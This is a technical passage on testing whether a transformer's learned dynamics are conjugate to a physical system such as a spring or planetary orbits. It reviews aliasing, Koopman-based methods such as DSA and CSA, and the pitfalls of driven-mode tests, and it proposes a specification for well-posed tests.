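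If h is a conjugacy from f to g, and f belongs to the flow φ, then h carries φ to a flow that contains g. Since the physical step map belongs to a flow, a map that belongs to no flow is not conjugate to it on the same region. Two states with the same successor, a negative determinant or an isolated cycle can therefore each rule out a conjugacy before anyone searches for h.

### One step map, many flows

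At 25 samples per second, the 7.12 Hz oscillator from Duthé and colleagues' experiments completes 0.2848 of a cycle between samples. An oscillator at 32.12 Hz completes 1.2848 cycles and arrives at the same point, so the two produce identical data. Engineers call this **aliasing**. In general, if an eigenvalue μ of the step map has angle arg μ (in radians), the frequencies that fit are

frequency = arg μ / (2πT) + k/T, for any whole number k.

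The step map determines the frequency only up to multiples of the sampling rate, 1/T. A frequency of 17.88 Hz also fits if only positions are used, because positions alone don't determine the direction of rotation. The decay rate is unambiguous because it depends only on the size of μ.

For orbits, the ambiguity affects the law of motion. In the Keplerian variables, the mean longitude λ advances by 0.2·a^(−3/2) per step. Adding a full turn per step leaves the step map unchanged, but the flow between samples then advances λ at the rate a^(−3/2) + 31.4 instead of a^(−3/2). Under this flow, a planet at a = 4 takes about 3 percent longer to complete an orbit than a planet at a = 1, instead of eight times as long.

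*Continuous averaging in dynamical systems* notes that there is even more freedom in choosing the flow if the law of motion may vary periodically with time. Resolving the ambiguity requires information that a single step map doesn't contain.

A second sampling interval can narrow down the possible frequencies. At 25 samples per second, positions fit 7.12, 17.88, 32.12 and 42.88 Hz, among others. At 30 per second, they fit 7.12, 22.88, 37.12 and 52.88 Hz, among others. After 7.12 Hz, the next frequency that fits both is 142.88 Hz. Using this method with a transformer requires a model that can handle several intervals. Such a model can also be checked for consistency, because two steps at interval T should have the same effect as one step at 2T. Duthé and colleagues mention Poseidon, a transformer for fluid dynamics that takes the time interval as an input and is trained using this property.

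A measured velocity also helps distinguish the two oscillators, provided the researcher knows it is the rate of change of the position. At equal amplitude, the 32.12 Hz oscillator moves about 4.5 times as fast as the 7.12 Hz one. The researcher can't make this comparison with unlabelled activations, because nothing identifies one as the rate of change of another.

Otherwise, the researcher has to assume something about the system. The usual assumption, the Nyquist criterion, is that no frequency exceeds half the sampling rate (12.5 Hz here), which leaves only 7.12 Hz. Duthé and colleagues chose their sampling rate to satisfy this criterion. For a simple oscillator, choosing the flow that moves least between samples gives the same answer. Both rules are reasonable, but they are the researcher's assumptions and aren't derived from the network.

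### Learned maps that merge states

Two different states never merge in finite time under a differential equation with smooth coefficients, but a neural network can map two different states to the same next state. *Noninvertibility in neural networks* (Rico-Martinez, Kevrekidis and Adomaitis, 1993) proposed searching for such pairs to find the range in which a network's predictions are valid.

Thirty years later, *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) turned the search into an optimization problem. The method looks for the two states furthest apart within a given square that share a successor. If the largest distance is zero, the network is invertible on that square. A solver can prove this for networks built from piecewise linear units.

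They applied the method to the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction. The trained network had a closed loop as its attractor, and some points on the loop had three predecessors, two of them off the loop. The network learned this flaw from its training data, which came from Euler's method. Euler's method moves each state in a straight line at its current rate of change, and it also sends different states to the same next state. The extra predecessors are therefore weaker evidence against the network than they seem.

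A network trained on accurate solutions of the Van der Pol oscillator did better. Its training states covered a square reaching 3 units from the centre in each direction, and it was invertible out to 3.08. Cui and colleagues also made nine sparser copies by setting 40 to 60 percent of the weights to zero. One copy stopped being invertible at 2.65, inside the training range. Non-invertibility is therefore a risk for learned maps, but it may occur outside the region that matters for a conjugacy test. In the Brusselator experiments, shorter time steps enlarged the invertible region.

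All these networks take the full state as input. In a transformer, merging windows is often harmless, as in the forgetting predictor, but it becomes a problem when the windows come from different physical states.

### Limit cycles and invariant circles

Sampling a limit cycle of period P at intervals of T turns it into a rotation. Each step moves every point forward by T/P of a turn, with position on the loop measured by travel time. If T/P is rational, every point returns after the same number of steps. If it is irrational, a single run gradually fills the loop. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) makes the same distinction for a discretized harmonic oscillator.

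A learned map may have a closed loop, called an invariant circle, in the right place, but with motion on it that differs from the true oscillator's. The loop can be frequency-locked, which typically means that it contains one attracting and one repelling cycle (Frouzakis, Kevrekidis and Peckham, 2003, *A route to computational chaos revisited*). Nearly all runs on the loop then converge to the same few points, so the map loses the phase information that the true oscillator keeps. Because the locked map's cycles are isolated, no flow can produce it. *Noninvertibility and resonance in discrete-time neural networks for time-series processing* (Gicquel, Anderson and Kevrekidis, 1998) studied locked cycles of this kind in networks that model an oscillating two-variable system.

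An inexact map can even be chaotic when the flow it approximates settles to rest. Frouzakis and colleagues re-examined an example by Edward Lorenz in which Euler's method approximates a differential equation with a stable resting point. At step sizes above about 1.39, the resting point becomes unstable for the approximation and a closed loop appears around it. At 1.91 the motion is chaotic. Exact samples of the flow would settle to rest at any interval, so the chaos comes from the approximation and not from the sampling.

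Learned maps can also get the onset of oscillation right. In *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer*, Sisodia and Jalan (2024) trained only the output weights of a recurrent network with 300 fixed random units. The data came from two coupled oscillators that are at rest when the coupling strength is just below 3.6 and oscillate above it. The network received the coupling strength as an input and was trained only at 3.65, 3.7 and 3.75. Its resting point became unstable at 3.62, where one pair of eigenvalues grew beyond magnitude 1. Their angle corresponded to 0.0358 cycles per step, close to the true frequency. A version with 50 units failed. The agreement at 300 units doesn't establish whether the motion on the learned loop is a pure rotation.

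Real data can be harder to model with a step map. Ricomartínez, Krischer and Kevrekidis (1992), in *Discrete- Vs. Continuous-Time Nonlinear Signal Processing of Cu Electrodissolution Data*, modelled copper dissolving in phosphoric acid. As the applied voltage changed, the reaction went from steady to periodic to apparently chaotic and back to simple oscillation. They report that learned step maps often cannot reproduce such sequences because the maps are discrete. They succeeded with a network built around a numerical integrator, so that it learned a differential equation.

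### The equation behind the steps

Learning a differential equation introduces a bias of its own. A neural ODE is a network that outputs rates of change, which a numerical solver converts into predictions. *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, apart from training error and a very small remainder, such a network learns the **inverse modified differential equation** rather than the true equation. The numerical solution of this modified equation, including the solver's errors, matches the true trajectory. *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2020) had already derived these equations for several kinds of network.

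The spring shows how large the difference can be. Euler's method adds T times the rate of change to the present state. To land exactly on the next sample f(s), the network must therefore output (f(s) − s)/T. With six samples per swing, T is π/3, and the two equations are:

| | Rate of change of q | Rate of change of v |
|---|---|---|
| True spring | v | −q |
| Learned with Euler's method | −0.477q + 0.827v | −0.827q − 0.477v |

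The learned equation describes a damped spring. Its accurate solution decays to 5 percent of its initial amplitude in one period of the true, frictionless spring. Yet Euler steps of the same equation match the frictionless spring exactly, so a conjugacy test would succeed on the step map but fail on the equation inside the network.

Shorter steps and better solvers reduce the discrepancy. When Zhu and colleagues trained networks on a pendulum, the error in the learned equation scaled as the step size to the power 1.01 for Euler's method and 1.97 for the midpoint method, close to the theoretical 1 and 2. They also proved that the learned equation for a frictionless system keeps its energy-conserving (Hamiltonian) form only if the solver is symplectic, meaning that it preserves that form. The damping occurs because Euler's method is not symplectic.

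The same idea might apply to transformers, which also advance by fixed steps. Duthé and colleagues suggest that a transformer could in principle approximate an inverse modified equation, but they offer this as motivation and leave testing it to future work. The test would compare the transformer's step map, learned from full-state observations, with the equation calculated for a reference solver. That equation can be calculated only when the true law is known, as Zhu, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Implementation and (Inverse Modified) Error Analysis for implicitly-templated ODE-nets*.

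A transformer contains no solver, so the researcher has to choose one, and the choice can make the result uninformative. For Euler's method, every step map F has an exact inverse modified equation with rate (F(s) − s)/T, even if F merges states, so finding this equation is not evidence that the transformer has learned a law of motion. It would be evidence if the equation stayed close to the true law and approached it at the predicted rate as the interval shrank.

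### Allowing time to run at a different speed

Two flows φ and ψ are conjugate if a single change of coordinates h works for every length of time t:

h(φ_t(s)) = ψ_t(h(s)).

If two flows are conjugate, their step maps are conjugate at any common time interval. The converse is false. For example, frictionless oscillators at 7.12 and 32.12 Hz have conjugate step maps at 25 samples per second, but their flows are not conjugate because conjugacy of flows preserves periods, and their periods differ.

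Conjugacy therefore allows rates of decay to differ but requires the timing on closed orbits to match. If a transformer learns an oscillator that turns by 60.1 degrees per step when the true one turns by 60, the learned oscillator repeats after 3,600 steps and the true one after 6. The step maps are then not conjugate, although few physicists would say that the network had learned different dynamics.

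**Orbital equivalence** requires only that h map trajectories onto trajectories in the same direction. Time can run at a different speed, which may vary from place to place. The flows at 60 and 60.1 degrees per step are equivalent in this sense. This is far too lenient for a test of gravity, because a model that moves every planet along the correct ellipse at constant speed, instead of speeding up near the star, would also count as equivalent to the true flow.

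A compromise is to allow rescaling time by one constant factor for all trajectories, like changing the unit of time. A small error in a spring's frequency then doesn't count as a mismatch. If h must also preserve the size of each orbit, an orbit's period must still depend correctly on its size.

None of these relations carries over directly to step maps, which allow only whole numbers of steps. A researcher can compare whole numbers of steps, such as two steps of one map with one step of another, but other speed ratios require choosing a flow first. That choice matters because of aliasing. For example, a spring sampled exactly once per oscillation has the same step map as a system that never moves, but no rescaling of time makes their flows equivalent.

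## What conjugacy tests can and cannot show for a transformer

A transformer's dynamics are conjugate to those of a physical system if some continuous, invertible map h satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), where f is the physical system's step map and g is the step map for the state the researcher has chosen for the transformer. Researchers can't try every possible h, so practical tests either check one that the researcher supplies or search a limited family. Their inventors applied these tests mainly to simulated systems and recurrent networks. With a transformer, the result also depends on which activations the researcher records and in which mode.

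### Comparing neighbourhoods

A continuous map keeps nearby points close together. Dłotko, Lipiński and Signerska-Rynkowska (2023), in *Testing topological conjugacy of time series*, turn this fact into several tests. Each one compares two recorded series, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …

The KNN test pairs points from two series with the same time index. For each aᵢ, it finds the k nearest neighbours and looks up the points of the other series at the same times. If the pairing is continuous, these points should be among the nearest neighbours of bᵢ. The score is the number of extra neighbours of bᵢ needed to cover them all, as a fraction of the series length, averaged over all i. FNN, a stricter related test, counts how often the distance between two neighbours grows by more than a set factor.

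ConjTest checks the conjugacy equation itself, for an h that the researcher supplies. It sends aᵢ and its neighbours along two routes:

- Move t steps forward in the first series, then apply h.
- Apply h, jump to the nearest recorded points of the second series, then move t steps forward there.

The score is the average distance between the two resulting sets, divided by the diameter of the second series. Dłotko and colleagues prove that the score tends to zero if h is a semiconjugacy and the second series gradually fills its compact state space.

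The tests were tried on rotations of a circle, which are conjugate only if their angles are equal or add up to a full turn. The reference series had 2,000 points and rotated by about 0.141 of a full turn per step.

| Second series | Conjugate? | KNN | ConjTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rotation in a nonlinear coordinate | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same, with noise added | Yes, apart from the noise | 0.150 | 0.142 |
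| Angle larger by 0.02 of a circle | No | 0.257 | 0.201 |
| Angle doubled | No | 0.003 | 0.586 |

The KNN score of 0.003 for the doubled angle reflects a real relation between the two rotations. Dłotko and colleagues treat the score as an error and state that the rotations are not even semiconjugate. But the map that doubles every angle is a semiconjugacy, because it is continuous, covers the whole circle and turns the first rotation into the second. It is not a conjugacy, since it sends opposite points of the circle to the same place. Pairing points by time produces this map because the second series has always turned twice as far as the first. ConjTest gave a high score because its candidate h was a different map.

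Running a test in both directions helps distinguish the two relations. Windows of the Lorenz variable z merge states that differ only in the signs of x and y. For windows of three z values, FNN gave 0.111 from the full state to the windows and 0.541 in the other direction.

A high ConjTest score is evidence only against the map h that the researcher supplied. Dłotko and colleagues note that finite data can provide evidence against a conjugacy but can't prove one. They also developed a search for h, but it works for systems on an interval, whereas the activations of a transformer layer have hundreds of dimensions. Even on an interval, a grid of resolution 21 allows about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ increasing candidates, so their algorithm improves one candidate step by step.

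### The Koopman operator

One can avoid searching for h directly by studying how measurements change instead of how states change. An observable u assigns a number to each state. The **Koopman operator** K turns it into the observable that gives the value of u one step later:

(Ku)(x) = u(f(x)).

K is linear even if f is not, because adding two observables and then advancing one step gives the same result as advancing each and then adding. For the spring, K turns position q into ½q + cv. It maps every linear function of q and v to another, so a 2 × 2 matrix describes K exactly on these functions. For the logistic map, K turns x into rx − rx² and x² into a polynomial of degree four. No finite list of powers is enough, so any finite matrix is only an approximation.

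If h is a conjugacy from f to g, it also translates observables. An observable w of the second system becomes the observable w(h(x)) of the first. Godara and colleagues write this in matrix form. Let Φ be a list of observables for the first system and Ψ one for the second, with Koopman matrices F and G. If P is the matrix for which Ψ(h(x)) = PΦ(x), then

PF = GP.

The nonlinear problem has become a matrix equation, but P is not an arbitrary matrix. It has to come from some h.

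### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which drops this last requirement. DSA first combines successive recordings into delay windows, reduces them to their main directions and fits a matrix that predicts the next window. It does this for both systems and then looks for the orthogonal matrix Q, a rotation possibly combined with a reflection, that makes the two fitted matrices most alike:

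distance = min over Q of ‖F − QGQ⁻¹‖.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks with different architectures. Each network had to remember the latest pulse on each of three input channels, and did so using eight stable resting states at the corners of a distorted cube. A method that compares trajectory shapes grouped the networks by architecture. DSA found distances close to zero between nearly all of them, which is correct because earlier work had found the same arrangement of resting states in every network. DSA also separated three kinds of network whose inputs had been adjusted to make their average trajectories indistinguishable.

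The spring shows how a test that allows only orthogonal changes of coordinates Q can miss a conjugacy. In position and velocity, the spring's step matrix F is a rotation. In the coordinates (a, b), the present and previous positions, its step matrix G has rows (1, −1) and (1, 0) and is not a rotation. F and G are conjugate, because the invertible matrix P with rows (1, 0) and (½, −√3/2) satisfies PF = GP exactly. But an orthogonal Q can only turn a rotation into another rotation, so it cannot match F to G, and the smallest distance over all Q is about 0.73.

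The original DSA procedure avoids this error by rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance. Two linear descriptions of the same runs then differ only by an orthogonal matrix, but this is not guaranteed when h is nonlinear.

### Why rotations are neither necessary nor sufficient

Godara and colleagues make both halves of this argument for Koopman operators in general. A conjugacy h produces an orthogonal P only if h preserves the measure that defines averages over the state space. For example, h preserves the length measure on an interval if it mirrors the interval, but not if it stretches part of it.

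An orthogonal match also need not come from a conjugacy. When an actual conjugacy h translates observables, the product of two observables translates into the product of their translations. Most orthogonal matrices don't preserve products in this way. For example, an orthogonal matrix can swap the constant observable with a rescaled x, which no relabelling of states can do.

Their counterexample uses Bernoulli shifts. A state of the first system is a sequence of zeros and ones, infinite in both directions, together with one extra bit. Each step shifts the sequence by one place and leaves the extra bit unchanged. The second system is the same except that its sequences can also contain twos. In both systems, every observable is a combination of infinitely many possible patterns at particular places, and each step shifts all the patterns in the same way. An infinite-dimensional counterpart of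 a rotation therefore turns one system's Koopman operator into the other's.

But the systems are not conjugate, because they have different numbers of periodic states. A sequence that repeats after n steps is determined by n symbols, so the first system has 2·2ⁿ states that return after n steps and the second has 2·3ⁿ. For n = 1 these numbers are 4 and 6. The counterexample uses the exact operators, so more data or larger matrices would not help.

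Ostrow and colleagues note that DSA can search over all invertible matrices if a researcher only wants to identify conjugacy. This fixes the error for the spring but not for Bernoulli shifts. For ordinary matrices with distinct eigenvalues, this search amounts to comparing eigenvalues. Redman and colleagues cite a theorem that supports this comparison for two systems that both settle to a stable resting point. Such systems are conjugate exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues are equal. They add that this equivalence fails for continuous spectra.

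The theorem does not cover planetary orbits. On a single orbit, the mean longitude advances by a fixed angle per step, which gives a Koopman eigenvalue. Across orbits with semi-major axes from 2 down to 0.5, this angle ranges continuously from about 0.07 to 0.57 radians, so there is no finite list of eigenvalues to compare.

### Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis

Godara and colleagues' alternative, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), allows only alignments that come from a relabelling of states. The researcher supplies a family of candidate maps h_θ. For each candidate, CSA fits the matrix P_θ that best satisfies Ψ(h_θ(x)) = P_θΦ(x) at sample points. The score is the smallest remaining error:

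distance = min over θ of ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖.

One experiment compared ten logistic maps, each described by 25 functions, either sines and cosines or Legendre polynomials. The distances between maps were computed first with both maps in a pair described by the same kind of function, then with one described by sines and cosines and the other by polynomials. A good test should give the same pattern of distances both ways. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA, and the normalized errors were 0.212 and 0.741, respectively.

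In another experiment, they distorted the state space of a simple contracting map; the distorted map remains conjugate to the original. The CSA distance stayed below about 0.08, while the DSA distance rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. Part of the difference may be because their version of DSA in this experiment does not rescale the windows, as the original DSA does.

CSA had a large advantage in all these comparisons because its candidate family always contained the true relabelling. Godara and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiments as a test of the principle, not of a finished tool. The results don't show how CSA performs when the family is wrong, and for a transformer nobody knows the right family in advance. The delay-window version of CSA also uses the known dynamics to compute future values from arbitrary states. One can do the same for a transformer's window map,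 since one can run the transformer from any window, but not for an arbitrary activation vector, which may not correspond to any window.

The family of maps must also not be too broad. The spring oscillates forever, while a system that halves both of its coordinates at every step comes to rest, so the two are not conjugate. Suppose we describe both by the observables 1, q and v, and let h multiply every state by ε. The CSA score is 0.71 at ε = 1 and 0.012 at ε = 0.01, and it tends to zero as ε shrinks. Each of these maps is continuous and invertible, but as ε shrinks they squeeze all the motion towards a point where both systems stand still. The families that Godara and colleagues used exclude such maps because they keep the ends of an interval fixed.

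Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) noticed a similar danger in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, where they trained one network to imitate the hidden states of many others. If they had fitted a map from the original networks to the imitator, training could have reduced the error by shrinking both the map and the imitator's motion to zero. They instead fitted the map from the imitator to the original networks, whose hidden states are fixed targets.

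### How an untrained network can pass

All these tests take the recorded series as given. In driven mode, the activations of a transformer that has learned nothing can pass even a perfect test.

Let S be the physical state space and f its step map, and suppose that the network reads a full window of clean measurements. Let P(s) now stand for the activation that the network computes when the physical system is in state s. Suppose that S is compact and that P is continuous and one-to-one. When the physical state moves from s to f(s), the new observation enters the window, and the activation moves from P(s) to P(f(s)). On the set of activations, define

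g = P ∘ f ∘ P⁻¹,

which converts the activation back into a state, applies f and converts the result into an activation. Then

g(P(s)) = P(f(s)) for every state s.

This is the conjugacy equation with h = P. Because S is compact, the inverse of P is also continuous, so g is conjugate to f. The argument does not use the network's prediction.

For example, an untrained layer can multiply the spring's last two positions by random weights to produce 768 numbers. Different pairs of positions almost certainly give different vectors. If the output weights are set to zero, the network always predicts 0, but in driven mode its activations are still exactly conjugate to the spring. If the same network receives pendulum data, its activations are conjugate to the pendulum instead.

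Dłotko and colleagues compared a trajectory of the Lorenz system with windows of measurements from the same trajectory, and defined h by matching points with the same time index. ConjTest gave 0.0 in every case, even for a single value of z, which cannot determine the three-variable state. It gave 0.0 because both routes in the test led from time i to the recorded point at time i + t. A version of the test that includes additional nearby points gave 0.406 for the single z value and 0.024 for windows of three x values. With measurements from a different trajectory, ConjTest itself gave 0.391 and 0.010 for the same two cases.

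Pairing a transformer's activations with the physical states that produced them builds in the same match. Fitting h on some trajectories and testing it on others avoids this, but not the wider problem, because the map P from states to activations is the same on every trajectory.

In practice, whether an untrained network passes depends on its architecture. In Ostrow and colleagues' later study of delay embeddings, the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor were already visible in the output of an untrained linear recurrent unit, whereas the transformers represented the attractor well only after training. For a transformer, a rising score during training might only mean that the layer has learned to preserve its input. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) applied DSA to recurrent networks and Mamba models in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*.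 Their results suggest that Mamba may not need to change its recurrent dynamics to learn simple tasks.

### Separating the network from its input

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since brain activity also responds to outside signals. *BRAID* (2025), a method for modelling neural recordings, notes that the dynamics of inputs can look like the brain's own when a model ignores those inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) extends DSA by separating internal from input-driven dynamics before comparing systems. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) describes the model that InputDSA fits, which predicts the next hidden state by applying one matrix to the present state and another to the input.

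For a transformer's activations z and observations y, the corresponding fit is

z(t+1) ≈ A·z(t) + B·y(t+1),

where A should describe the network and B its response to the input. As with other fitted update maps, many pairs of A and B fit clean physical data equally well. For the network that copies the spring's last two positions, the true A only moves the newest position into second place, so it forgets everything within two steps. But a least-squares routine that chooses the smallest coefficients returns

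A = (⅓, −⅓; ⅔, ⅓), B = (⅔; ⅓),

where a semicolon separates the rows. This A describes an oscillation that turns by about 55 degrees per step and shrinks to 58 percent of its size each time. It belongs neither to the network nor to the spring, so this method needs disturbed inputs too.

### What free runs and update maps can establish

The simplest reply to the triviality argument is to test the model in free-running mode, where its predictions are fed back as inputs. The network that always predicts 0 then fills its window with zeros and stays there, while the spring keeps oscillating, so the network correctly fails the test.

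But a free run mostly tests the model's behaviour. Let Φ be the window map, and let A(W) be the activation that the network computes from window W. If A is continuous and one-to-one on a compact set of windows that Φ maps into itself, the same proof applies with Φ in place of f. The activations are then conjugate to the window map, whatever the layer does with its input. If the model predicts well, they are also conjugate to the physical system. A pass therefore establishes that the model's predictions have the right dynamics and that the layer gives different states different activations. It doesn't establish that the layer carries out the dynamics, since a raw copy of the window would also pass.

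True observations also remain in the window for a while. In Liu and colleagues' forecasts with a context of 100 positions, all 50 true points were still in the window when the model made its last prediction. This is a fair test of forecasting, but the model never has to predict from a window that contains only its own predictions.

Claims about the inside of the network need an update map that the model can be shown to use, for instance with a swap test on the activations it describes. Cotler and colleagues' condition for networks with inputs is useful here. They ask for one map V between hidden states that works for every input. For two update maps U and U′, the condition is

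V(U(z, y)) = U′(V(z), y) for every activation z and every observation y.

If y may differ from what the physical system would produce, a network can't pass the test just by following its input. But a planet has no input, so the network has to be compared with another network or with an observer of the planet, such as a Kalman filter.

A conjugacy test should compare outputs as well as hidden states. When Cotler and colleagues compared image classifiers using both, the classifiers separated by how much data they had been trained on. The method could not detect this difference from hidden states alone.

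### One network, several verdicts

Even in free-running mode, the same network can pass or fail a conjugacy test depending on how the researcher defines its state. Suppose a network reads four positions of the spring and computes the contracting predictor, which is exact on true trajectories and gradually removes errors. Suppose also that, at the newest token, the middle layer stores the last two positions and the final vector stores only the predicted position.

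| State | Windows included | Conjugate to the spring? | Semiconjugate to the spring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole window | All | No | Yes |
| Whole window | Only those from true trajectories | Yes | Yes |
| Middle layer | All | No step map exists | No step map exists |
| Middle layer | Only those from true trajectories | Yes | Yes |
| Final vector | Only those from true trajectories | No step map exists | No step map exists |

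The middle layer has no step map on all windows because the next prediction also depends on two older positions that the layer doesn't store. The final vector has no step map even on true trajectories, since a single position doesn't determine which way the spring is moving. If the network took only two positions as input and predicted exactly, its window map would be conjugate to the spring on every window. These results are consistent because each is about a different map.

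DSA can hide the difference between a layer where a single activation carries the full state and one where it does not, because its delay windows combine several successive activations. The experiment with 240 networks used 75 delays. For the final vector in the table, one delay is enough to recover the spring's full state, so DSA could report a match even though a single vector does not carry that state. DSA is therefore acceptable for testing whether the sequence of activations comes from the same dynamics, but not for testing whether a single activation carries the state.

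The choice of windows has a subtler effect on methods that fit matrices, such as DSA and CSA. Both fit their matrices to the recorded points, so those points determine where the match has to be good. If most orbits in the sample are nearly circular, errors on the few elongated ones hardly affect the score.

Accepting semiconjugacy lets a long-window transformer pass the test despite its extra dimensions, but it also admits trivial matches, such as a map onto a system with a single state. Redman and colleagues' eigenvalue criterion has this weakness because it identifies a semiconjugacy when one system's eigenvalues are a subset of the other's. Every system has the eigenvalue 1, which belongs to the constant observable, so sharing only that eigenvalue is not evidence of similar dynamics. The test must therefore require a semiconjugacy from the network onto the complete physical state, including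 velocity.

### Finite data and tolerance

A parameter change too small to detect in any given finite recording can still break exact conjugacy. For example, two oscillators that turn by 60 and 60.1 degrees per step are not conjugate as step maps, but if they start together, their positions agree to within 5 percent of the amplitude for 28 steps. With that tolerance, they would pass a 10-step test and fail a 100-step test.

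Looking further ahead does not always improve a conjugacy test in a chaotic system, because even two copies of the same system separate over time. Dłotko and colleagues found that ConjTest-type scores for the Lorenz system, where lower is better, rise with the number of steps t. A window of two x values at t = 10 could even score better than a window of three at t = 40, so scores are comparable only at the same t.

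The threshold for a pass is just as hard to choose in the abstract. Dłotko and colleagues ran the logistic map at r = 4 from the starting points 0.2 and 0.21. ConjTest gave 0.017, although both series came from the same map. Changing r to 3.99 for one series, which makes the maps non-conjugate, raised the score to 0.099. A threshold of 0.01 would reject both pairs, and a threshold of 0.1 would accept both. KNN gave over 0.8 in both cases, because pairing chaotic series by time index makes no sense when they start at different points.

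Guilhot and colleagues compared pairs of recordings that contained the same piece of a Lorenz trajectory with different noise. DSA's score changed the least as the noise decreased, by 0.017, compared with 0.045 and 0.039 for two measures of shape. But DSA's scores were the furthest from zero even though the underlying motion was identical, so a DSA distance can't be interpreted without reference pairs.

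Redman and colleagues set a significance threshold by randomly shuffling the Koopman eigenvalues of two systems into two new groups and measuring the distance between the groups. For two optimization methods known to be conjugate, 25 percent of the shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one, so the difference was not statistically significant. No shuffle did so for pairs that are not conjugate. This is a sensible check against false alarms, but a lack of significance can also result from too little data. It should count as evidence of conjugacy only if the same amount of data is enough to reject a pair known to differ.

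### A specification for a well-posed test

Godara and colleagues argue that researchers should state their assumptions about relabellings, since every method makes some. The list of assumptions is longer for a transformer. Under the specification proposed below, which is not an established standard, the researcher fixes six things before running the test.

1. Mode. A claim about what the model predicts requires free runs, with a stated decoding rule and a stated treatment of the window or cache. A claim about how the model computes requires an update map fitted with disturbed inputs and checked with a swap test. A match in driven mode alone supports neither claim.

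2. State. The researcher names the layer, tokens and directions that make up the state, or names the whole window. If the test uses delays, the state includes the delayed activations.

3. Domain. For a planetary model, this could be bound, counterclockwise orbits with semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2, eccentricities up to 0.8 and one position every 0.2 units of time. Windows that no orbit produces need a separate test. The sampling interval matters because aliasing gives different flows the same step map.

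4. Allowed relabellings. These should be continuous and invertible, with a limit on how much they may stretch or shrink distances, and they should reproduce the observed positions. The researcher fits them on one set of trajectories and tests them on another. If a semiconjugacy is acceptable, it must lead from the network to the complete physical state. No such choice will separate the complete Newtonian and Keplerian descriptions unless it also excludes ordinary nonlinear changes of coordinates.

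5. Tolerance. The number of steps and the threshold should come from reference pairs of the same length and noise level. Some should be conjugate by construction, such as two simulations of the same orbits in different coordinates, and others should be known not to be conjugate.

6. Baselines. The same procedure should run on an untrained network, on the raw window and on a wrong physical system.

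Each baseline checks for a different error. If an untrained network of the same architecture does as well as the trained one, training did not produce the match. If the raw input window does as well as the activations, the layer may only be preserving its input. If the model matches a wrong physical system as closely as the right one, the test allows too broad a set of relabellings or too large a tolerance.

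The wrong system should be a plausible mistake. For planets, one candidate is a force that falls off as 1/r^2.1 instead of 1/r². Its orbits look almost elliptical, but nearly circular ones rotate by about 19 degrees per revolution. At a = 1, that adds up to roughly 60 degrees over the 100 positions of Liu and colleagues' trajectories, which should be easy to detect. The two systems are also not conjugate, because no continuous, invertible map turns a curve into a surface. Under Newton's law a planet retraces a closed curve in its state space, while under the altered law it typically fills a surface.

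The researcher can also feed this system's trajectories to the network trained on Newtonian orbits and record the activations in driven mode. If these activations match the altered law as well as the usual ones match Newton's, the driven test is measuring the input. In a free run from a Newtonian start, by contrast, the law has to come from the network.
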